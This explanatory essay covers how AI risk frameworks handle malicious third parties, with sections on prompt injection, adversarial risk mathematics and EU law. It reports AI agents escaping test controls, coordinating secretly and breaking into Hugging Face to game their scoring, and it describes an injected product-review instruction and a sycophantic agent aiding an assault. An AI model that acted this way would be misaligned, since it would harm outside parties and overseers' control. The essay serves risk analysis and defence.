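# Malicious third parties in AI risk management: whether frameworks should anticipate them and what organisations can do to prevent harm

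## How does a malicious act differ from an accident?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm by accident, for example when it gives a false answer or when someone relies on it in a situation its makers never considered. It can also cause harm because someone uses it or tampers with it in order to do harm. The people who write risk frameworks, meaning the standards, laws and company policies for handling such dangers, have to decide how much of each kind to cover. This is harder to decide for malicious acts, because the organisation that built or runs the system did not commit the act and may know nothing about the person who did. However, its choices about what the system can do and who may use it still affect how easy the act is.

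### Risk management and its vocabulary

Organisations that manage risk formally mostly follow the same steps, which Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists as identification, analysis, evaluation, mitigation, and monitoring and review. Suppose an online shop's customer-service page has an AI agent that reads messages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The shop's staff first identify what could go wrong, such as the agent refunding the wrong person. They analyse how that could happen, how often and at what cost, then evaluate whether the shop is willing to accept the risk. If the risk is too high, they mitigate, or treat, it, perhaps by having an employee approve every refund over €200. Some risk remains after any such measure, and this is called residual risk. The staff then monitor the risk, because the agent, the customers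 and the shop's rules all change.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes this continuous cycle from risk assessment, the part of it that finds and rates a system's risks. Khlaaf also distinguishes three terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an agent having the power to pay out money. Risk is the hazard weighed by its probability and severity. The simplest scheme multiplies the two, so a €50 mistake that happens once in a thousand conversations counts the same as a €5,000 mistake once in a hundred thousand. "Threat" is a term from computer security for an event that could expose a system's secrets, corrupt it or take it offline, and Khlaaf treats it as a type of hazard. Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because "threat" also suggests a hostile actor,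 and some AI risks involve no clear one.

Another company probably built the model behind the shop's agent. That company is the developer ("provider" in EU law), and the shop, which uses the model in its business, is the deployer. A third party is anyone other than the organisation whose risk management is under discussion, including that organisation's own customers when they act maliciously. From the developer's point of view, the shop is therefore a third party.

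### Intent, and the two malicious routes

People usually sort AI risks by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attack. It illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to see whether it matches. This catches noise but not Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to go with it. To detect her changes, Alice and Bob need a secret key that Eve lacks.

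The shop's agent may misread the returns policy and refuse a refund it should have paid, which is an error. A customer may type the wrong order number, and the agent, without checking, cancels a stranger's order. The customer was careless, but the harm is still accidental because nobody intended it. A fraudster may use the same chat window to get help wording a notice about a delayed parcel and a small customs fee, then send it to ten thousand people who have never heard of the shop. An outsider may also hide an instruction in a product review. When the agent reads the review to answer a question, it follows the instruction and sends customers' addresses to the outsider. Planting commands in material that an AI system reads is called prompt injection.

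The fraudster and the outsider, who are often grouped together, both intend harm but pursue it in opposite ways. The fraudster commits malicious misuse. They are an authorised user, the agent works much as its owner intended, and the victims are outside the conversation. The outsider attacks an AI system that someone else runs, turning it against its owner and users, and may never chat with it. Protecting against one does not protect against the other, because an agent that ignores every hidden instruction will still draft the fraudster's customs notice.

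Lin and colleagues put both under security. Khlaaf uses "safety" for harm a system does to its surroundings and "security" for harm the surroundings do to the system, which puts the fraudster under safety.

| What happens to the shop's agent | Does anyone intend harm? | Direction of the harm | Under the definitions of Lin and colleagues | Under Khlaaf's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misreads the returns policy | No | From the system outwards | Safety | Safety |
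| A careless customer cancels a stranger's order | No | From the system outwards | Safety | Safety |
| A fraudster uses it to write fake notices | Yes | From the system outwards | Security | Safety |
| An outsider hijacks it with a hidden instruction | Yes | From outside into the system | Security | Security |

The two schemes disagree only about the fraudster. Depending on which scheme it follows, a company will assign the fraudster either to the team that reviews the agent's answers or to the team that guards the network. A company that never settled the matter may find that neither team is watching. A user can also attack a system in order to misuse it, for example by tricking a model past its safeguards (a jailbreak) to defraud strangers.

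The shop's concern about the fraudster should depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools. Anyone can write a fake customs notice by hand or with another chatbot, so the shop's agent adds little risk. The hijacking adds more, because it was not possible until the shop installed the agent and gave it access to the addresses.

### Which measures fit which kind of harm

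Chin sorts measures by whether the risk they address is intentional. Six address intentional risks: customer identity checks, detection and disruption of malicious uses, stronger model security, stronger cybersecurity in general, a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards against misuse are good enough), and government control of AI as a dual-use technology (one with both peaceful and harmful uses). Only two, better accountability and analysis of what caused past failures, address unintentional risks. The second list is short partly because Chin puts other remedies for faulty systems under a separate heading, competence.

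Lin and colleagues sort risks by type of system instead. For chatbots, their safety column covers invented facts, discriminatory or toxic answers, and behaviour that conflicts with human values. Their security column covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, data confidentiality, and deliberate use of the chatbot to produce disinformation or malicious code.

The shop needs different measures for accidents and malicious acts. Once the staff find out why the agent misread the policy and correct it, nobody will try to get around the correction. A confirmation question ("Is this your order?") will catch most mistyped numbers, but it won't stop the fraudster, who would just answer yes. To limit fraud, the shop can restrict the agent to questions about the shop's own orders and watch for accounts that make odd requests. The surest protection against the outsider with the hidden instruction is to give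 the agent no way to send addresses out. Having a human approve large refunds helps in several of these cases, which is one reason the measure is so popular.

Testing for malicious acts also differs from testing for accidents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses a public benchmark to examine one privacy failure. The testers put a person's email address into the text that a model is reading and count how often the model gives it away. With no encouragement, GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, never did. When the text also contained one example of a model disclosing such an address, the rate rose to 51%, and with three examples it rose to 84%. The model is long out of date, so these rates should not be taken as current. Still, a tester who tried only ordinary conditions would have recorded no disclosures from a model that gave the address away more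 than half the time when the text included examples of disclosure.

A security breach can also cause a safety failure. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a self-driving car and crashes it. Conversely, an attacker can exploit an existing flaw, such as a model's tendency to accept whatever it reads. Protecting against accidents can also conflict with protecting against attacks. Openness about how a system works helps engineers find faults, but it may also show attackers which weaknesses to exploit.

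### Cases that do not fit

Khlaaf objects to defining safety as the prevention of accidents. Safety engineers ask whether a system harms others, and a system can do that while working exactly as its owner wished. Other writers think two categories, malice and accident, are too few. One scheme in Chin's survey of the field has four: misuse, misalignment (roughly, a system that pursues aims its makers did not want), mistakes and structural risks, which arise from the way many systems and institutions interact. Chin treats intent as one of seven dimensions. Another is the source of the risk, which may be a human, an AI system or a mixture. Galdon Clavell and colleagues put the number of AI risk taxonomies at at least 74, so the field has not settled on one.

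Recklessness has long been difficult to classify. Suppose the shop's manager knows that the agent sometimes pays refunds to the wrong people, but switches off the approval step anyway because it slows things down before Christmas. Nobody intends harm, so the harm is accidental by definition, but analysing its cause would achieve little because the manager already knew it. One of the taxonomies that Chin surveys, built around accountability, gives "willful indifference" its own class, alongside weaponisation by criminals and by states. Recklessness probably fits better there than among accidents, since a reckless manager needs the same restraint as a dishonest one, which is a second person with the power to refuse.

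A crime is harder to classify when the system itself encouraged it. Suppose a customer, furious about a lost parcel, tells a shop's AI agent that the driver needs teaching a lesson. The agent, which its developer tuned to please customers, agrees and helps work out when the driver will be in the street. The customer then assaults the driver. This is malicious misuse because the customer intended the harm. But the agent's eagerness to agree is also an ordinary defect, and would have been one even if the customer had calmed down. The shop needs a way to notice the customer's intention, and the developer needs to correct the flattery. Classifying the case only as misuse would let the developer blame the customer for a defect in the agent.

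### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with lighter safeguards than its public products have. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

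The best evidence on why the agents attacked Hugging Face is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had a test task that no one could solve, and the attack grew out of their joint search for a way to trick the automatic scoring. METR had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The reasoning mentioned getting at the scoring program or information about it in 97 cases, finding solutions in 89, and helping other agents in 21. Scoring was the main motive for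 about 60% of the agents. Hugging Face and OpenAI put more emphasis on the agents' search for answers, but in both accounts the agents were not aiming to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis also said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The break-in was also not an innocent mistake. METR found no agent whose reasoning treated it as an intended part of the task, and many agents' reasoning described it as out of scope. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the test server, and another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours still joined in.

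METR acknowledges several limits to this evidence. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators suspect that its summaries were too charitable. OpenAI could also remove non-public material from the published text, although METR states that it disclosed any important removals. The agreed scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

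For Hugging Face, the incident was an attack, and the defences that mattered were the same as those against any human intruder. For OpenAI, it was accidental harm on the usual definition, since no person intended it. Yet the measures that suit it come largely from the intentional side of Chin's table. OpenAI's remedies include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, closer monitoring and further training of the models' conduct. Intent may be the wrong test for choosing safeguards. Like burglars, the agents kept trying other ways in, and an estimate that treats failures as random is unreliable against anything that does this.

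California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models could hack and behaved unpredictably, deliberately removed protections while testing them, used a test environment with known kinds of weakness and no proper oversight, and in the preceding weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. He adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and seeks binding orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A public interest law nonprofit has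 sued separately, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

These are allegations, but much of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI. The company says an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. It also says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what that meant, and that the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the company's technical findings as an admission that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The two sides disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, it learned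 this from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's August account attributes the discovery to an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, after which it notified Hugging Face.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press reporter Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may help to show that OpenAI was no worse than its rivals, but it also implies that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem. It remains an open question how specific that foresight has to be. By July OpenAI had reason to expect that its agents would reach the internet. It is less clear whether it also had reason to expect an attack on another company's servers, and no court has yet ruled on this.

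## Why does a deliberate attacker change how risk is calculated?

Multiplying a hazard's probability by its severity works best when the probability does not change in response to the defences. Suppose the online shop's agent misreads one refund request in a thousand. If the staff tighten the checks on changes of address, that rate stays the same, because customers do not write more confusing messages in response. A fraudster, however, can watch which requests the agent refuses, guess what the staff are guarding against and try something else. The chance of each kind of fraud then depends on how well the shop guards against the others, so the staff cannot rate them one at a time.

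Engineers can count how often a hardware part breaks and treat the next breakage as chance. But software, as Khlaaf points out, fails systematically. A design flaw causes the failure under particular conditions, and only a change to the design or its surroundings removes it. The error rate a company measures in its software therefore partly reflects how often ordinary users happen to create those conditions, whereas an attacker can create them on purpose.

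### A rare fault that an attacker can repeat

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 randomly worded messages makes the shop's agent pay a refund it should refuse. With ordinary customers the shop loses one refund per thousand messages, which it may be willing to accept. A fraudster can send 1,000 messages just to find one that works. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

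1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

In 10,000 messages, ordinary customers would trigger the fault about 10 times. A fraudster would need about 1,000 messages on average to find it, and could then resend the successful message 9,000 times to collect refunds.

Making the fault rarer helps less than it seems to, because when p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by n. If the staff make the fault ten times rarer, the fraudster regains the same 63% chance by trying ten times as often, which may take little effort if a program sends the messages. Limiting the number of tries works better. If the shop blocks any account after 20 suspicious requests, a fraudster with one account has only a 2% chance of finding the fault. But 50 accounts give the fraudster 1,000 tries again, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the shop can stop one person from opening that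 many accounts.

The formula is a simplification. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they will often need fewer tries than random guessing would. But a language model's output is partly random, so a message that worked once may fail the next time. Staff may also notice the first wrong payment and correct the fault before the second.

### Two ways in

A second illustrative example shows how a deliberate attacker affects where to spend money on defence. A fraudster can claim that a parcel never arrived, which works with probability 0.5, or send a doctored receipt, which works with probability 0.3. The staff improve their parcel tracking and cut the first figure to 0.1. If the fraudster picks a route at random, their chance of success halves, from 0.4 to 0.2. A fraudster who knows the odds switches to the doctored receipt, so their chance falls only from 0.5 to 0.3. A manager who looks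 at the average of the two routes may therefore overestimate the improvement. Once the parcel claim's chance of success falls below 0.3, reducing it further does nothing against the informed fraudster, even if the claim becomes impossible. Against this person, some of the money already spent on tracking was wasted, and any further spending on it would be too.

If a reduction of 0.1 costs the same on either route, the staff could have brought both down to 0.2 for the same money.

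| How the fraudster behaves | Chance of success at first | After cutting one route to 0.1 | After cutting both to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a route at random | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Picks the better route | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tries both routes in turn | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Making the parcel claim impossible gains nothing only if the fraudster has a single attempt. As the last row shows, it would lower the chance of success from 0.37 to 0.30 against someone who can try both routes. The staff therefore need to know how the attacker chooses a route and how many attempts they can make, but a formula that multiplies probability by severity includes neither.

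### The argument over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued about this problem for two decades. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. In 2006 DHS completed its first assessment of bioterrorism, using probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each. According to the National Academies, DHS said it based its approach on work on nuclear reactor safety. For each of 28 biological agents, the analysts drew a tree of 17 steps leading to the exposure of civilians. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' choices.

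DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The review committee's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) found the work mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety, but noted that nobody had designed event trees to model intelligent adversaries. It suggested adding red teams, people who play the attacker. The final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was much harsher. It listed mathematical mistakes and questioned how DHS had modelled terrorists. The committee's central objection, quoted in the National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), was that probabilities of terrorists' choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". This means analysts should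 work out what an attacker would do from the attacker's aims and options, instead of asking experts to guess it at the start.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the committee restated the case for a wider audience and imagined applying the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as a weapon, and multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant. The example shows what goes wrong when experts treat the parts of a plan as independent events. Someone who has decided to destroy the towers will look for a weapon that can do it, so the choice of weapon follows from the choice of target. The example is a little unfair, because any particular plot is improbable and a sound analysis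 adds up a great many of them.

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) criticised the formula itself. He objected that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the resulting risks do not add up properly, and that the scores do not show how best to divide a budget. He also objected that the formula ignores correlations between its parts. For example, suppose a warehouse has no guard one night in ten, a burglar comes one night in ten, and any burglary on an unguarded night succeeds. Multiplying the two figures gives a successful burglary on one night in a hundred, but a burglar who watches the guard and comes only on the unguarded nights succeeds on one night in ten.

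Replying to a draft of the Research Council's review, DHS (2008) argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered how terrorists think, and recalled that one committee member had agreed this was possible. It also reported that a simpler analysis of the same agents had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities, but agreement between two of the department's own methods does not show that either can predict an attacker. Its best argument was against the committee's proposed models, in which the attacker always finds the most damaging plan. DHS considered this unrealistic for a biological attack, which has many complicated steps whose effects even the US government cannot reliably predict. Terrorists act on the harm they expect to cause, and they may be wrong about it.

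In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) also defended probabilistic methods, while accepting that terrorists adapt and that game theory may help. They held that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the threat is a terrorist, a storm or a machine. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed. Suppose experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of it. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look unlikely to work. The attacker then carries out the third, so publishing the ranking has made it wrong. If the attacker instead trusts the experts and picks whatever they rate most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true, even a random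 one.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may know things that the defender does not. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with type A and 91% with type B, and unskilled attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. Type A still had the higher overall success rate, at 505 of 1,100 attempts (46%) compared with 110 of 1,011 (11%) for B, because skilled attackers nearly always chose A. A defender who sees only the overall rates would naturally guard against A, but the attackers know whether they are skilled. If they respond by moving to B, their success rate roughly doubles. An AI company that ranks its weaknesses by how often past attacks succeeded could make the same mistake.

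In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to a critical letter from Ezell, Brown and Cox (2011) added that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have, and warned that impressive accuracy figures can mislead. The developers of a US military system for forecasting crises found that they could come close to 80% accuracy largely by predicting that current conditions would continue, but such a forecast misses every new conflict. Brown and Cox's claim that expert forecasts of adversaries tend to be slightly worse than random guesses is less well supported, since it relies on research into political predictions in general.

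Both sides of this dispute had a stake in it. Cox and Brown sat on the committee that Parnell chaired, and Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. A later Research Council committee concluded in 2010 that it had found no DHS risk methods adequate for supporting decisions, other than those for natural disasters, because nobody had tested their validity. The 2013 committee, which was studying the spread of nuclear weapons, could not identify a successful use of probabilistic risk assessment in security, though it allowed that secrecy might be the reason. It found methods based on game theory promising, but they had no proven record either.

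### Modelling the attacker's choice

The usual alternative is an attacker–defender model. For each way of spending the budget, the defender works out which attack would be best for the attacker and how much harm it would do, then chooses the spending plan that minimises that harm. The shop's staff would have arrived at 0.2 for both routes this way. A three-stage model also covers the defender's response once the attack has begun, which for the shop might mean how quickly someone can freeze payments.

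In a worked example from Brown and Cox's first paper, the best defence depends on what the attacker can find out. An attacker who cares only about succeeding can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target has no defences. The defender can concentrate on one target, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts deaths to 200,000 at either. The attacker may be able to research in advance whether a plan will work. The table gives the expected deaths, assuming that an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A.

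| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defender concentrates on B | Defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who looks only at the 30% and 60% will protect B. That is the right choice in the first row, but a bad one if the attacker can do research, because the attacker will switch to A whenever the research shows that an attack on B would fail. If the defender cannot tell which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is to split the budget. They describe the last row as the lowest risk to the defender because it is the only one in which the attacker might give up altogether. On their own figures, though, research makes attacks less frequent but more likely to succeed, and the chance of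 a successful attack is 72% in that row, compared with 60% in the first.

Adversarial risk analysis is an intermediate method. According to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, it differs from ordinary game theory because it does not assume that each side knows the other's aims and options. The shop's staff might think it 70% likely that the fraudster knows the odds and 30% likely that the fraudster picks at random. They would then estimate the fraudster's chance of success at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47 before the improvement to parcel tracking and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27 afterwards. This partly answers the objection that real attackers are not all-knowing, but the 70% is still a guess.

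Reinhardt and Jha, in *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, argue that the well-known failures came from poor practice, not from probabilistic methods themselves. They treat game theory, adversarial risk analysis and even simple scoring systems as approximations to one ideal calculation, which would include uncertainty about the attacker's aims, knowledge, abilities and way of deciding. They may well be right in principle, and Brown and Cox themselves wrote that the usefulness of probabilistic assessment depends on how analysts do it. But it is still disputed whether anyone can get good enough numbers for the calculation.

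Some analysts prefer to measure how difficult an attack would be rather than estimate how likely it is. An engineer can similarly state how much more load a bridge can bear than it needs to, without predicting the weight of the next lorry. Such a margin would be very useful in computer security, but *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2024) acknowledges that Sandia's researchers did not yet have a workable way to measure it.

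### Analysing accidents and attacks together

An organisation that uses one method for accidents and another for attacks can miss harms that involve both. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases apart, despite efforts to combine them. Khlaaf finds gaps in both safety and security techniques when people apply them to AI. Hardware safety methods examine the failure of individual parts and overlook harm that arises from the system as a whole. Threat modelling from computer security may overlook what the system does to other people. Khlaaf recommends starting from frameworks that examine whole systems, such as the US military's safety standard MIL-STD-882E.

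The systems engineers William Young and Nancy Leveson developed a method that begins with the losses an organisation cannot accept, whatever their cause. Analysts identify the conditions that could lead to each loss. They then map who or what controls the system, and look for commands that would create those conditions if given at the wrong time or not given at all. They ask why this might happen only after these steps, and consider faults, human errors and attackers together.

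For the shop, one unacceptable loss is the disclosure of customers' addresses. The dangerous condition is an agent that can both read the addresses and send messages to strangers. A programming error, a confused employee or a hidden instruction could cause the agent to send the addresses out. Removing its ability to contact strangers is the surest protection against the hidden instruction and also deals with the other causes, so the staff need not estimate how likely any of them is. The method does not show which losses to spend money on preventing first, and it can still miss a route that none of the analysts thinks of.

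### Testing and designing AI systems

A clean test result is weaker evidence that an AI system is safe when someone may deliberately attack it. If testers send 1,000 random messages and find no fault, they can be 95% confident only that faults occur in fewer than about three in 1,000 messages. An attacker who also has 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs at that rate. Testers therefore have to search for the worst behaviour they can get from the system, and they should report how many tries they made and how skilled they were so that others can compare their effort with an attacker's.

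DHS's argument that attackers are often ignorant is also less reassuring for AI than for bioterrorism. A terrorist group may get one chance at a biological attack and learn little beforehand. Someone with access to a chatbot can try thousands of messages and see each answer within seconds, so an attacker who starts by guessing may soon learn which approach works better. This applies mainly to getting past a model's safeguards. If the model gives advice on a difficult crime in the physical world, the attacker may still have no easy way to check whether it is right.

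A risk estimate also goes out of date whenever the defences change. Once the shop's staff improve parcel tracking, they should re-examine the risk from doctored receipts, because fraudsters will switch to those. They should also reassess the risk when the developer updates the model or the shop connects the agent to a new tool. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should cover a system from early development until its retirement, and that safety cases for advanced AI models concentrate too much on the decision to release. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because they did not crash in tests.

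An organisation can limit the damage from an attack even when nobody can estimate how likely the attack is. If the shop caps the agent's refunds at €2,000 a day, it will lose no more than that through the agent in a day, whichever method the fraudster uses. Brown and Cox similarly urged DHS to spend less effort guessing where terrorists would strike and more on helping power grids and other infrastructure keep working or recover quickly. However, the cap may make honest customers wait for their money on a busy day.

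A limit on refunds also protects only the shop. It doesn't reduce the losses from fake customs notices, which fall on strangers. A developer whose model could help with crimes elsewhere often has no such limit to set, and can only make the help harder to get. It then has to decide which attackers to plan for, because preparing for one who knows everything would mean refusing many harmless requests. Developers make that choice using threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and how.

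## Do existing standards and laws cover malicious third parties?

Standards and laws partly determine which attackers a company plans for, by listing the uses and abuses that makers must consider before they sell a product. The oldest of these rules cover machines, medical devices and vehicles. Many of them rely on the idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend but could predict. Lawmakers have adopted the phrase in AI law, where it is unclear whether it includes crime.

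### Foreseeable misuse in product safety

ISO/IEC Guide 51, last revised in 2014, advises the committees that write international safety standards. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as using a product in a way the supplier did not intend, where this "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A note explains that this includes the behaviour of all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Typical cases are a toddler chewing a toy and a worker removing a saw's guard to work faster. The worker acts deliberately but does not want to hurt anyone. The definition does not mention people who intend harm, so each committee has to decide whether its standard should cover them.

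IEC 61508 is the basic standard for electronic safety controls in industry, such as the automatic shutdown system of a chemical plant. Its 2010 edition requires engineers to look for hazards from faults, reasonably foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they judge such action reasonably foreseeable, they should also analyse the security threats. The standard lists malice separately, so its drafters probably did not think that foreseeable misuse included it.

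ISO 14971 (2019), on medical devices, notes that foreseeable misuse can be intentional, and it names data and systems security among the risks to manage. A manufacturer therefore has to consider an intruder who changes an insulin pump's dose over its wireless link. It is less clear whether the manufacturer has to consider a relative who uses the pump's own buttons to poison the patient, because intentional misuse counts as foreseeable only if it is readily predictable.

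ISO 21448 (2022) deals with driver-assistance and automated driving systems that work as designed but not well enough, for example when low sun blinds a camera. It covers drivers who overestimate the system and stop watching the road, but excludes people who deliberately alter the system or use it to cause harm. Cyberattacks are left to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A carmaker that follows both standards could still overlook someone who uses an unaltered car's automation as a weapon, because that person neither misunderstands the system nor hacks it.

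### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and will apply from 20 January 2027. Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is almost the same as Guide 51's, but the regulation also mentions attackers explicitly. According to recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, new digital technologies bring risks from "malicious third parties", and manufacturers should take proportionate measures limited to protecting the product's safety.

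The binding requirements are in Annex III. Under section 1.1.9, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify the software and data on which the machine's safety depends and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.

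An intruder might log into a warehouse robot with the factory password, which nobody changed, and switch off the sensor that stops the arm when a person comes near. This attempt is easy to foresee, and under these duties the manufacturer should have designed the robot to withstand it. If the same intruder only copies the warehouse's delivery schedule, nobody is in physical danger and other cybersecurity laws apply. It is less clear whether the manufacturer must guard against a foreign intelligence agency that exploits a previously unknown flaw, because the regulation gives no test for which attempts are foreseeable or which measures are proportionate. Recital 51 partly reduces this uncertainty for manufacturers, because a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme can create a presumption that the machine meets the requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them.

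These sections cover attacks on a machine but not its malicious misuse. For example, they don't cover a worker who deliberately drives a forklift into a colleague, because the worker hasn't corrupted anything. Recital 69 also treats a machine as non-compliant only under conditions of use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and assault is not lawful. Read literally, this would undermine section 1.2.1 too, since hacking a machine is usually a crime. It is more sensible to read recital 69 as covering how people use a machine and section 1.2.1 as covering outsiders who interfere with it, and a recital cannot override a binding requirement in any case.

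The regulation accounts for attackers less well when it sorts machines by risk. The Commission decides which kinds of machine need a stricter assessment before sale, and the European Union lists the evidence it must consider. This includes harm from past use or foreseeable misuse, known defects, accidents, "close calls" and at least four years of accident data. A kind of machine that nobody has yet attacked will have no record of harm from attacks, however easy it is to hack. The listed evidence is mostly about accidents, though the Commission may also consider other relevant information.

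### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control a safety function in a product. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current definitions. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, an approach that terrorism analysts found hard to apply to people who adapt. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". This definition does not include Guide 51's phrase "readily predictable" or the word "lawful".

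Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose, estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add any that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale. It must also adopt measures to reduce risks, but the drafting is weaker on misuse here, because the clause refers back to the risks of intended use and does not mention misuse. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information.

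Whether Article 9 covers crime depends on how Article 3(13) is interpreted. For example, a recruiter might use an applicant-ranking system to find young women who live alone, and pass their addresses to a burglar. This is human behaviour outside the system's intended purpose, so whether it is covered depends on whether the provider could reasonably foresee it. Employers know that staff with access to personal data sometimes abuse it, and the provider could respond by hiding addresses until the interview stage.

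The best argument that foreseeable misuse can include crime comes from a recent amendment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban that requires some providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when preventing their systems from generating child sexual abuse material. Making such material is generally a crime, and a defined term normally has the same meaning throughout an act. The counterargument is that the phrase comes from product safety, where it usually means carelessness and shortcuts, and that the amendment concerns only one unusually serious kind of abuse. The first argument seems stronger, though it would require a provider to consider only those crimes that are reasonably foreseeable for the particular system.

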